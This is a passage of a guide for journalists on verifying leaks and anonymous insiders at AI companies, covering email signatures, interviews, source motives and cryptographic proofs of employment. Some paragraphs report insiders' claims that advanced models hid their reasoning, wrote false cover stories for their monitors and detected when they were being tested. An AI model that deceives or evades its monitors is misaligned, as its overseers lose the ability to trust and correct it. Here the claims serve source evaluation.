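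In the most common version, RSA, the server turns the fingerprint of the signed material into a large number, h, and uses a secret number, d, to compute s = h^d mod n, the remainder after dividing h^d by n. The published key consists of n and another number, e. The checker computes s^e mod n, which gives back h if the signature is genuine, and compares the result with the h it calculates from the email itself. If someone has changed the date or a sentence, the two numbers won't match. Nobody knows a practical way to find d from n if n is large enough.

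A valid signature shows that the domain's server signed the message, but not who sent it, so an email that a thief sent from an employee's account would pass. The signature also doesn't show whether the message is true, or whether the leaker left out a reply that changes its meaning. An email that reads "hide the failed run" could be genuine even if the recipient refused an hour later.

The check also needs the original message file, because a screenshot, printout or pasted copy lacks the signed data. A genuine email can still fail the check, since mailing lists often add a footer, which can break the signature.

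Old emails can be harder to verify because domains replace their keys from time to time and may remove the old public ones, so a verifier may have to find an archived copy. Some old keys were also weak. In 2012 the mathematician Zachary Harris used about $75 of rented computing time to work out Google's private key, which was only 512 bits long, and could then sign emails as Google. In 2020 Matt Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that Google publish its retired private keys. Anyone could then forge an old signature, so thieves could no longer prove that stolen emails were genuine. If a company did this, a signature would be good evidence only if somebody had recorded the email before the key was published.

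### The emails on Hunter Biden's laptop

In October 2020 the New York Post published material from a laptop that had apparently belonged to Hunter Biden, son of presidential candidate Joe Biden. Many people suspected a Russian operation like the one against Macron. The Washington Post later obtained a portable drive said to hold the laptop's contents and asked Green and another security expert, Jake Williams, to examine it separately. The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that they verified nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails (about 17%) by their signatures.

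The Macron archive had a somewhat higher share, about 29%. WikiLeaks published 71,848 of its emails in searchable form in July 2017 and marked 21,075 as verified by DKIM. Most emails in both collections failed to qualify, but an email can be genuine without a usable signature.

The most famous email on the Biden drive was unsigned. It discussed a business deal and referred to "the big guy", widely taken to mean Joe Biden. Tony Bobulinski, one of its recipients, said publicly that it was real. His word is weaker evidence than a signature would have been, because he had fallen out with the Bidens. The Post also looked for outside confirmation of what it reported. Swedish government records matched emails about an office Hunter Biden rented, bank documents from Senate investigators matched others, and some recipients confirmed what they had received.

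emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022) quotes the Post's main article, in which experts cautioned that hackers could have faked even the valid signatures on emails from Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, if they had broken into the company. The experts thought this much less likely with Google. A verifier who receives a signed email from an AI lab should therefore ask whether anyone has recently broken into the lab's mail system.

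Many people had handled the drive, and some had added files to it long after the laptop went to the FBI. Green and Williams found no clear evidence of tampering, but earlier users had deleted logs that might have revealed it. Snopes' *Latest in the Hunter Biden Laptop Saga* (2022) reports that another expert, Mark Lanterman, examined the data for CBS News in November 2022 and judged it authentic. CBS had obtained its copy from the source who gave the laptop to the FBI, so fewer people had handled it. The Washington Examiner's *Hunter Biden’s laptop is 100% authentic, forensic examination concludes* quotes a fourth examiner, who objected that DKIM is only part of checking email and pointed to thousands of Biden's own photos and videos. The photos and videos are good evidence of who used the laptop, but they can't rule out that someone later added a single file.

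The Post was right in March 2022 to say that it could not verify most of the drive, and readers who concluded that the material was fake were wrong. To avoid the same problem with an AI leak, a verifier can store an untouched copy of every file on the day it arrives, record each file's fingerprint, and work only on duplicates.

### Checking documents that have no signature

Much of what an AI insider could leak, such as staff chat messages, internal web pages and test logs, has no DKIM signature to check. Email that never leaves a company's own system may not have one either. The verifier has to examine the contents of such material and consult people who know the company.

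An internal consistency check compares the parts of a document with one another. In a test log, for example, the individual results should add up to the reported score, and the model version should have existed on the stated date. Suppose 95% of genuine logs and 80% of forged ones would pass, now that software can produce tidy tables. The likelihood ratio of genuine to forged would then be only about 1.2 for a pass and 0.25 for a failure, so a failure is stronger evidence of forgery than a pass is of authenticity.

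Former employees can notice things an outsider would miss, as the engineer who reviewed the delivery-app document for Platformer did. CBS's experience with Hodges suggests showing them the document itself, but first asking what such a document normally looks like, so that they don't adjust their memory to fit it. Two former employees who reply separately are better than one, since one may have a grudge or be wrong about a format.

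Usually only the company can settle whether an internal document is authentic. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say, including "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages about children were mistaken and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

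A company's confirmation that a damaging document is real is very strong evidence, because a company is very unlikely to admit to a document it never wrote. Once Meta had confirmed the document, readers no longer needed to trust whoever had given it to Reuters. Establishing how often Meta's chatbots had behaved in this way still required evidence from actual conversations. Meta changed the rules before the story came out, so a reporter who plans to test a model's behaviour should do so, and save the results, before contacting the company.

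A denial is much weaker evidence. If a company would deny 90% of false allegations and 60% of true ones, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.67. Silence can be weaker still. CBS showed the Killian memos to the White House shortly before the broadcast, and officials did not dispute them. The programme's team took this as support, but Bush's staff had no originals to compare the memos with and no particular reason to know what was in Killian's files.

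### What two dozen sources can establish

Some leaks involve no document. In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them. The report cited more than two dozen sources inside and outside the companies. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

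The number of sources supports some of these claims much better than others. The public already knew that the companies had stronger models than they sold, because an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Each employee who spoke knew their own opinion first-hand, so two dozen people are plenty to show that some employees were worried. They are weaker evidence of how common the worry was, because the companies employ thousands of people and the worried ones have more reason to talk to a reporter.

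How well supported the claim about hidden reasoning is depends on how many of the sources had seen the tests. Mills describes the sources as "familiar with the internal debates", but an employee can follow a debate about a test result without having seen the result. If three people ran the test and told twenty others about it, a reporter could collect 23 matching accounts, but the twenty secondhand accounts would not be independent corroboration.

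By the formula for discounting correlated reports, 24 sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth roughly seven independent ones. At 0.3 they are worth about three, and at 0.5 fewer than two. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI lab employees, but it is probably high. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers have moved between the two since. They read the same internal posts, meet at the same conferences and sometimes live together. A reporter who asks each source to suggest another may raise the correlation further, because sources tend to suggest friends who already agree with them.

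Sources can also pick up the same idea from public statements. In September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Mills quotes the post. The post makes the anonymous accounts more believable, because a senior employee said something similar under their own name. But many of the sources had probably read it before they spoke to Axios.

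Even so, the sources disagreed about the remedy. Some thought the control problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. That makes it less likely that they had agreed on a story beforehand, although they could still all have relied on the same mistaken test. The companies' replies also support the sources' account slightly. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company denied the problem in its reply, but neither confirmed that a model had deceived its monitors.

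A reporter can learn much more by asking every source how they know. Someone who ran the test can describe the set-up, and someone who heard about it can say from whom. Tracing these answers back might show that two dozen sources all rely on three witnesses and a memo. Two witnesses from different companies who had run separate tests and had not discussed them would support the claim about hidden reasoning better than twenty colleagues who had read that memo.

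## What can an interview show about knowledge, motive and honesty?

An interview lets the verifier ask a claimed insider how they know something, and it can expose someone who doesn't know the job. A person's manner in an interview is a poor guide to their honesty, although many interviewers believe they can judge it that way.

### Telling lies from truth

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were lying. The judges had only a brief encounter with a stranger and no polygraph or special training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, partly because people tend to assume others are honest.

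The judges believed 61% of the truthful speakers and 53% of the liars, so the likelihood ratio for honesty is about 1.15 when a judge thinks the speaker is honest and 0.83 when the judge thinks the speaker is lying. If a source has an even chance of being honest before the interview, a good impression raises that chance to 54% and a bad one lowers it to 45%, so neither should change what a verifier does next.

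Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Another meta-analysis, of 108 studies, found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students, and that people who were confident in their judgments were no more accurate than hesitant people. A veteran reporter is probably about as accurate as an intern at judging whether a source is honest.

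In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested two explanations that researchers have offered for these results: people may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few signs to see. People do hold some doubtful beliefs. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere think liars avoid eye contact, and Hartwig and Bond found that people judging honesty strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). But the lack of signs is the more serious problem. In an analysis of 158 possible cues, most had no connection with lying and the rest had only a weak one, so teaching interviewers to watch for better signs can't achieve much.

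Judging people by their manner is also likely to hurt honest insiders. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. An engineer who could lose a career over the interview has a strong motive to be believed, while a prankster may be relaxed. An engineer who explains things badly may also seem incompetent, and so dishonest.

Most of the lies in this research were minor ones told to strangers. An interview with a whistleblower can last for hours, and a verifier may well do better than 54% with that much time, mainly because the whistleblower will make more statements that the verifier can check.

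### Live video

Until recently, a video call was fairly good evidence of who someone was. The verifier could compare the caller's face with a photograph on a company page or a recorded conference talk. Software can now replace a caller's face with another person's during a call, matching the caller's expressions, while a second program changes the voice. A forger can make the copy from the same photographs and talks that the verifier would use for comparison.

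In March 2025 a finance director at a multinational company in Singapore joined a Zoom call with people who looked like its senior executives, and then sent fraudsters about $500,000. Police said the callers were deepfakes. A journalist who has never met the claimed insider would be easier to fool than a finance director, who has some idea how the company's executives look and talk.

Some interviewers ask the caller to turn sideways or pass a hand across their face. This can expose a recording or poor deepfake software. Passing is weak evidence that the caller is genuine, because better software passes too, and the verifier can't tell which software a forger might have.

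Past press quotations don't prove that a claimed insider is real. Waugh (2026) reported in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* that another three widely published experts promoted by the public relations industry appeared not to exist. Someone who quotes a claimed insider may have relied on an earlier reporter who never checked.

A verifier loses little ability to detect lies if a source keeps the camera off. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged lies more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker. A verifier who requests video is also asking a frightened employee to give a stranger a recording of their face.

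### Holding evidence back

Psychologists have developed interview methods that rely on what people say instead of how they look. One is strategic use of evidence, which they designed for police interviews with suspects. The interviewer already knows something relevant but does not mention it at first.

1. The interviewer asks for a full account in the suspect's own words.
2. The interviewer asks specific questions that cover the known fact without revealing it, including questions that would rule out an innocent explanation.
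3. The interviewer reveals the fact only when the account is fixed, and asks the suspect to explain any conflict.

Suppose police have a suspect's fingerprints from a stolen bag. A guilty suspect who doesn't know this may deny having been near the bag, while an innocent one who moved it to reach a shelf has no reason to hide that. If the police mention the fingerprints at the start, the guilty suspect can claim to have moved it too.

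In a Swedish experiment published in 2006, police trainees who had learned the method judged about 85% of mock suspects correctly, compared with about 56% for those who had not. That is much better than the usual results, but the researchers gave the trainees true and relevant evidence. A verifier often has no such evidence, or has a former employee's mistaken recollection instead.

The Washington Post used the same order with Jaime Phillips. A reporter showed her the fundraising page only after she had described her job. If the reporters had mentioned the page in their first call, she could have prepared a story to fit it.

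Unlike a guilty suspect, who hides what they know, a false insider pretends to know more than they do, so the verifier has to use the hidden fact to test the source's knowledge. Suppose a confirmed former employee has told the verifier that a storage failure stopped a lab's evaluation work for a week in May. The verifier could ask the source to describe that month, then ask whether anything held up the team's work. If 80% of real team members would mention the failure, but only 10% of impostors would guess something like it, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the source being real. If the source describes an ordinary month, the ratio is 0.22, which is a reason for doubt, although the source may have been on holiday.

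The verifier must avoid giving away the answer. A leading question such as "Was that when the storage failed?" invites the source to agree, and a hoaxer who fails with one newsroom can use the detail to prepare for the next newsroom.

### Asking for details that can be checked

The verifiability approach is based on the idea that liars want to give plenty of detail to sound convincing, but want to avoid details that could expose them. They therefore tend to describe feelings, private conversations and what a room looked like, while a truthful person is more likely to mention a named witness, a recorded meeting or a payment.

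The interviewer tells the source beforehand that checkable details will matter, then looks at how many the account contains. The warning is meant to help truthful people, who can usually think of more such details, while liars have fewer they can add without risking exposure.

In pooled experiments, truthful accounts had more checkable details than false ones, by roughly half a standard deviation. In a random pair of one truthful and one false account, the truthful one would have more such details about 64% of the time. That difference is too small to justify accepting or rejecting a source on the count alone. The details are more useful when the verifier checks them, as the Post did when Phillips named an interviewer.

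Whistleblowers also have good reason to leave out such details. A colleague's name or the date of a small meeting could identify the source or get the colleague into trouble. A low count is therefore much weaker evidence of lying when it comes from a frightened engineer than when it comes from an insurance claimant. The verifier can ask for details that are safer to check, such as when an internal tool stopped working for the whole company or what a speaker told a large staff meeting.

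AI models make this method more time-consuming for the verifier. A hoaxer can ask a model for 40 plausible details, and each may take a reporter an hour to rule out. It makes sense to check only two or three that a real employee would be very likely to get right and an outsider would not.

### Technical knowledge and local knowledge

A few years ago, a stranger who could explain why a large training run becomes unstable had probably trained models or worked with people who did. Today anyone can ask a chatbot during the call and read out the answer. Suppose 95% of real training engineers would answer a hard technical question well. If 20% of impostors could once do the same, a real engineer was almost 5 times as likely as an impostor to give a good answer. If 90% of impostors can do it with an AI model's help, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06.

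A bad answer is also weak evidence, since lab employees specialise. Someone who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge may know little about how the company arranges its chips. The verifier should first ask what the person's job was, then ask only questions that someone in that job would have to be able to answer.

Knowledge of how a particular team works is still hard to fake. A chatbot can describe how labs generally test their models, but an impostor can't learn from it that one team had to book a particular model through a shared calendar, unless someone has published that fact or given it to the chatbot. If asked for such details, the chatbot will probably make up plausible ones.

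The verifier needs someone who can recognise made-up answers, because otherwise a confident false answer sounds the same as a true one. A confirmed former employee from the team the source claims to have worked on is best, and should write down the expected answers before hearing the source's.

These are questions a verifier might ask someone who claims to have trained or evaluated models.

| Question | What it tests | What could check the answer |
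|---|---|---|
| Tell me about the last training run you worked on that went wrong. How did you find out? | Memory of a specific event | A former member of the training team |
| Who could stop a run, and how would you have reached them? | How decisions worked in practice | A former colleague's description, written down beforehand |
| Take me through your last evaluation, from asking for the model to reporting the score. | Routine work | A former evaluator |
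| When a model failed a test, where did the result go and who could open it? | Access to the material behind the allegation | A former evaluator, or a log the source later supplies |
| What do the company's published descriptions of your tests leave out? | Knowledge beyond the public record | The published report, then a former evaluator |
| Which systems could you not open? | The limits of the person's access | Someone who had the same job |
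| Did you see this yourself? If not, who told you, and how did they know? | First-hand knowledge | A separate account from the other person |

Interviewers can easily overlook the question about systems the source couldn't open. Real employees are often locked out of folders, but a forger may be tempted to claim access to everything, much as whoever forged the delivery-app document made it support every allegation at once.

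Local details no longer show inside knowledge once a company publishes them, as OpenAI did with the name of its internal software store. Someone who broke into an employee's account could also have read about the calendar, the failed run and the locked folders.

### What Coxon and Kokotajlo gave up

An interviewer can also ask why the source is speaking, who helped them, and what they stand to gain or lose. A large personal sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, and two former lab employees have publicly made or risked one.

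Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been there for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. This answers the suspicion among sceptics, noted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), that companies talk about AI's dangers to make their products seem all-powerful.

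The answer is good as far as Anthropic is concerned. But Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and if frightening talk does raise the value of AI companies, it could raise OpenAI's too. It could also lead to laws that reduce the value of both companies, which he accused of "gambling with our lives". It is therefore unclear whether his remaining shares gave him a reason to frighten people or a reason not to.

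Coxon also gained from leaving. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* describes how he became famous overnight and notes that he would have more career choices than a week earlier. He could hardly have counted on this, since many earlier warnings had attracted little attention. The relevant evidence of his sincerity is what he could reasonably expect when he resigned, which was a guaranteed financial loss and an uncertain amount of publicity.

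Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left the company in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage, but this doesn't weaken his refusal as evidence of sincerity, because he refused before he knew how the company would respond.

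Kokotajlo's shares had already vested, so he risked property he owned, while Coxon gave up shares he would have received by waiting. The amount Kokotajlo risked is also public. Both men's choices are strong evidence that they meant what they said, since an employee who only wanted attention could have found a cheaper way to get it.

A source's personal sacrifice is not much evidence that their warning is accurate. Suppose a verifier thinks a source is 70% likely to be sincere, then learns that the source made a sacrifice that a sincere person is eight times as likely to make as an insincere one. The probability that the source is sincere rises to about 95%. If sincere sources are right about this kind of claim 40% of the time and insincere ones 10%, the probability that the claim is true rises only from 31% to about 39%.

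Some of Kokotajlo's claims could be checked without relying on his character. Reading the agreement he refused to sign would show whether it restricted criticism. His concerns about future AI systems could not be checked against a document in this way, and he could be wrong about them even if he was right about the agreement.

Coxon made several kinds of claim, which need different evidence. He was in a good position to report what his colleagues believed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger spoke under his own name about beliefs he also held, so Coxon's shares hardly matter on this point. But two sincere people agreeing does not show that those beliefs are true.

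Coxon's account of the companies' conduct was more limited than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. This admission counts in his favour, because someone determined to damage Anthropic would have claimed to have seen such a compromise. It also means he was not accusing Anthropic of a specific act of misconduct. Gizmodo reports that he acknowledged revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

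Even the length of his time at Anthropic is easy to get wrong. A Fortune headline referred to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but according to the article, those three years included his time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An interviewer would need to ask which company he was at when he saw each thing he described.

In October, Coxon told the New York City Council that leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing objectives their developers did not give them (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). The better evidence for this claim comes from the companies, since OpenAI had already published examples of its models doing things nobody had asked for. The claim would be just as well supported if Coxon had kept all his shares.

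A source who has sacrificed nothing may be equally sincere. Someone with a family to support or a work visa may be unable to resign, and an employee who stays can still see what the company is doing. A loss that the source did not choose is weaker evidence of sincerity than a voluntary one. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave another reason, which she denies. Being fired may also give a source a grievance.

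### Does it matter who is helping?

Critics of Coxon focused on his friends. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement worried about AI before he joined either company. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) presents the resignation as part of a media campaign planned by that network. Goertzel still thinks Coxon's fears are sincere and his technical record is real.

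Coxon had plainly prepared for publicity, since he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. The newsletter Obsolete rejected the idea that a campaign explained the response to his post. It argued that if a fake grassroots effort could get more than 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a reasonable point about the public's interest, but it doesn't rule out planning, because a prepared message can still be popular. The number of views also doesn't show whether the message is true.

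Goertzel's account, if correct, weakens the inference that Coxon became alarmed because of what he saw inside the labs. If he was equally alarmed before he arrived, his alarm is little evidence of what was there. The verifier should ask Coxon what he believed when he joined and which observation changed his mind, or made him leave when he did. Other researchers can check what he told Mills, that models were becoming harder to monitor and often detected when someone was testing them.

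On the other view, backing from campaigners should count little against a source. People who worry about AI are more likely to notice safety problems and to resign over them, so a rule against sources who already had such worries would exclude many of the most attentive witnesses. An engineer who has never spoken to a reporter may also need a lawyer, an introduction and somewhere to live, and campaigners are often the only people offering that help, while the company has lawyers and press officers.

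This second view seems right for claims that someone else can confirm. If a campaign group hands over a test log and the company admits that it is genuine, the group's politics no longer matter to the log's authenticity. They matter more when the claim depends on the source's judgement, or when the group chose which logs to hand over, because it can mislead a verifier with genuine logs by leaving out a test that the model passed.

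Hidden backing deserves more suspicion than open backing. Obsolete describes how marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per video to spread warnings about Chinese AI from Build American AI, a group linked to an industry-funded political committee. Reporters also connected the group to two X accounts that appeared to take opposite sides in the AI debate. Someone who received similar tips from both accounts might have mistaken them for independent corroboration.

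The verifier can ask a claimed insider who introduced them, who is paying their costs, who helped write the statement and who chose the documents. Refusing to name a lawyer is understandable, but a false answer is serious because it conceals something the verifier needed to know. If two sources have the same adviser, the verifier should ask each what they knew before they met that person.

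## How can an insider prove employment without giving a name?

Many insiders will talk only if their names stay secret. *Anonymous Sources*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), covers 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases the group had documented in nearly a decade. Sixteen of the 30 concerned AI safety. AIWI selected these cases, so they don't measure how common anonymous leaks are. Still, a verifier who insists on a name will lose some sources. These sources need proof of membership, which is evidence that they belong to the company and need not reveal who they are.

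### Emails, payslips, colleagues and lawyers

An email from a work account shows that the sender controls an address at the company. But it also gives the verifier the sender's name, and the company can read the message on its own mail server. Having the verifier write first is no safer. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp describes tools that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built with Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers. The lab rejected the usual confirmation email because an employer who saw one arrive could guess what the employee was planning. Anyone who had stolen the employee's password could also send or answer these emails.

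A payslip the source already has at home creates no new trace at work, but it shows a name, a salary and often a home address. If the source blacks those out, the resulting image is about as easy to fake as a staff badge.

A colleague's word is good evidence if the verifier already knows the colleague. The source then has to trust that person to keep quiet when managers ask questions. If the source suggested the colleague, the verifier has to check both of them, since two hoaxers can vouch for each other.

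A lawyer can inspect the source's passport and employment contract, then tell the verifier only that the client works at the company. The lawyer learns the name but normally has a professional duty to keep it confidential, and a court can't force the verifier to reveal a name they never had. Lawyers who lie about a client risk their licence, so they have a reason to tell the truth, but they may still miss a forged contract. The verifier should call the lawyer on a number from the official register, because a hoaxer can invent a law firm, and ask which documents the lawyer saw and whether they met the client in person.

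Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* explains that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission accept anonymous reports if a lawyer files them and handles all contact. A whistleblower who wants a financial award eventually has to give the agency their name. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has a commercial reason to recommend lawyers. But GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* also reports demand for them. Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, and most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away.

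Non-lawyers can vouch for insiders too. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance of US citizens. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the letter promised that the organisers verified signatures and that signers could stay anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. Readers had to trust the organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company. That was probably good enough for a letter, because a few impostors among 450 signatures would hardly change its meaning, but one failed check could discredit a lone whistleblower's whole story.

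### Ring signatures

A source who doesn't want to trust a colleague or a lawyer could use cryptography instead. With an ordinary digital signature, as with DKIM, the signer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. When the key belongs to one person, the signature proves who signed, which an anonymous source wants to avoid.

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) proposed the ring signature, which proves only that one member of a group signed a message. In the paper's example, a cabinet minister wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. A normal signature would reveal his name, while an unsigned message would give the journalist no reason to think a minister wrote it. With a ring signature, he lists the public keys of the whole cabinet and proves that he holds one of the matching private keys, without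 showing which.

Each public key defines a calculation that turns one number into another. Anyone can do the calculation, but only the holder of the matching private key can reverse it. Suppose the ring consists of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and Ben is the leaker. The message determines a target, say 90, and the results of the three members' calculations have to add up to it.

1. Ben picks random numbers for Ana and Chloe and puts them through those two people's public calculations. He gets 31 and 44.
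2. To reach 90, he needs a result of 15 from his own calculation.
3. He uses his private key to work backwards from 15 to the number that produces it.
4. He publishes the message, the three public keys and the three starting numbers.

The journalist puts the starting numbers through the public calculations, gets 31, 15 and 44, and checks that they add up to 90. An outsider could pick numbers for any two members but couldn't work backwards for the third. All three published numbers look random, so the journalist can't tell that Ben worked his out and made up the others. If someone changes the message, the target changes and the check fails.

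The real scheme uses very large numbers and a more complicated rule than addition, because Rivest and colleagues found that a forger could sometimes produce the required sum without any private key. Under their rule, the results are encrypted one after another with a key that depends on the message, and the last output must equal the starting value, which closes the chain into a ring. In a ring of r people, nobody can identify the signer from the signature with a probability above 1/r, however much computing power they have.

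The other members don't have to agree to any of this, or even know about it, so the leaker needs no accomplices. But colleagues become suspects for a message they have never seen. A leaker who wants to claim credit later can generate the other members' numbers from a secret starting value and reveal that value when it is safe.

The leaker chooses who is in the ring, so a hoaxer could list 49 real employees and one invented employee whose key the hoaxer controls. The signature would still be valid. The verifier therefore has to confirm that every key on the list belongs to a real employee.

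*Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* identifies only one real use of ring signatures, in the cryptocurrency Monero, where they make payments hard to trace. To use one, a whistleblower needs colleagues who already have public keys tied to their real identities, and few AI employees do. The social network Nostr gives its users such keys, and a tool called Nostringer can make rings from them, but it has had no formal security audit. According to the post, few Anthropic or OpenAI employees are likely to join Nostr. A commenter suggests using keys from Signal, which many employees may already have, but the normal Signal app doesn't display those keys.

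The same post includes a message whose ring has two members, the post's author and Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency. Mathematically, either could have signed it, but any reader can guess that the post's author did. A ring of AI researchers would have the same weakness if only one of them had been complaining about the message's subject for months.

### Proofs from a work email or login

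Most employees have an account at their company's domain, and a zero-knowledge proof can use that account without revealing the account name. The source's computer runs an agreed program on private data, such as an email, and produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and gave a particular answer. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the data.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version of ZK Email, which works with the DKIM signatures that mail servers add to messages. The program checks the signature, reveals the domain in the sender's address and hides everything else. If two employees made proofs from different emails but revealed the same parts, nobody could tell the proofs apart. A laptop made a proof in as little as 3.8 seconds and checked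 one in about a fifth of a second.

Having an email from a company doesn't prove that someone works there, since rejected job applicants have them too. The source has to prove that they wrote the email. Trapp describes a solution in which a tool generates a random grocery list and the source sends it from their work address to their personal one, so the employer sees only a grocery list. The source then uploads the email, and a server checks the DKIM signature and the list. However, whoever runs the server could read the address on the uploaded email. Combining the list with a zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because the source could reveal the list and hide the address.

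StealthNote, a website where employees post anonymously under their company's name, uses a Google login instead. When someone signs in to a website with Google, Google returns a signed statement of their name, email address and company domain (Lisa A., 2025, *StealthNote*). StealthNote has Google include a fingerprint of the user's message in that statement, so the signature also covers the message. The user's browser then makes a proof that reveals the domain and the fingerprint but not the name or email address. This works only if the company's accounts run on Google.

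The employer may still identify the source. Google's *OAuth log events* explains how company administrators can look up which user authorised which outside app, with the date and the user's IP address. The source can't easily tell beforehand whether signing in to StealthNote would appear in those logs. If it did, and only one employee had signed in that week, the company could identify the source without breaking the proof. Companies also have other ways of tracing leakers.

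Trapp also describes a check that needs no account. Large companies own known blocks of internet addresses, so a server can recognise a connection from the office. The tool disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website, and the server issues a signed token stating that an anonymous user recently connected from the company's network. But outsiders sometimes have access to office networks, and small companies may not own a recognisable block. Trapp replies that, in Psst's experience, outsiders seldom pose as insiders at large organisations, and that lawyers or journalists would filter out false reports later. This is reasonable for a service that stores reports, but it doesn't help the journalist who must filter them.

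Anonymous proofs also make it hard to count people, because five messages with valid proofs from one domain might all come from the same employee. A system can attach a tag to each account to show which messages came from the same one. Londhe and colleagues warn that the mail provider that received the original email may then be able to connect the tag to a person.

### What a website showed a logged-in user

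Former employees have usually lost their work accounts, but some still have a LinkedIn or GitHub profile on which they once confirmed a work email address. The Harvard lab built a browser extension that proves this confirmation with TLSNotary, a tool for proving what a website showed a logged-in user.

Screenshots are easy to edit, and so are recordings of encrypted web sessions. The browser and the website share the same secret key, so the user can rewrite a recording and it will still look authentic. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a second computer therefore has to take part while the page is loading. In the more private of TLSNotary's two modes, this computer helps run the encryption, so the user can't alter the page afterwards and the second computer can't read it. The user then reveals only selected parts, such as the half of an email address after the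 @ sign.

Trapp writes that the process happens entirely on the source's own device, but according to TLSNotary, a session without an outside witness would convince nobody. Even with a witness, the proof fully convinces only the person who ran the witness, because that person and the source could have invented the session together. A journalist who is online at the time can run the witness and needn't trust anyone else. An editor who looks at the result the next day has to trust whoever ran the witness, whether the journalist or an outside notary. Requiring several independent notaries to agree makes cheating harder.

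The proof has to cover LinkedIn's confirmation of the insider's work email address, not the job title, because anyone can type "OpenAI" into a LinkedIn profile. For a former employee, the confirmation shows that they once controlled the address, but not when or why they left.

Most of these tools are not ready for a frightened person to use alone. TLSNotary released its first beta version on 14 November 2026, though some projects were already using earlier versions. PSE's *TLSNotary*, the developers' roadmap, scheduled a production-ready version for the second half of the year and listed work on supporting the newest web encryption standard as paused. Anyone who installs the browser extension gets a warning that it can "read and change all your data on all websites". The table includes the lab's other tools, with their status taken from Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and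 Collective Safety with Psst*.

| Method | What it proves | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | Someone on a list of key holders signed the message | In use for Monero payments; Nostringer is unaudited |
| ZK Email | Someone has an email signed by the company's server | Open-source software that its developers call production-ready |
| StealthNote | Someone with a Google work account wrote the message | Public website |
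| Grocery-list email | Someone sent a chosen text from a work address | Live demo |
| Office network check | Someone connected from the company's network | Prototype |
| LinkedIn or GitHub check | The site had confirmed someone's work address | Prototype that relies on beta software |

### Stolen, borrowed and shared accounts

Hiding the address makes a stolen account harder to discover. A verifier who can see whose account sent an email may be able to reach the owner some other way and ask whether they sent it, but an anonymous proof doesn't show whom to contact.

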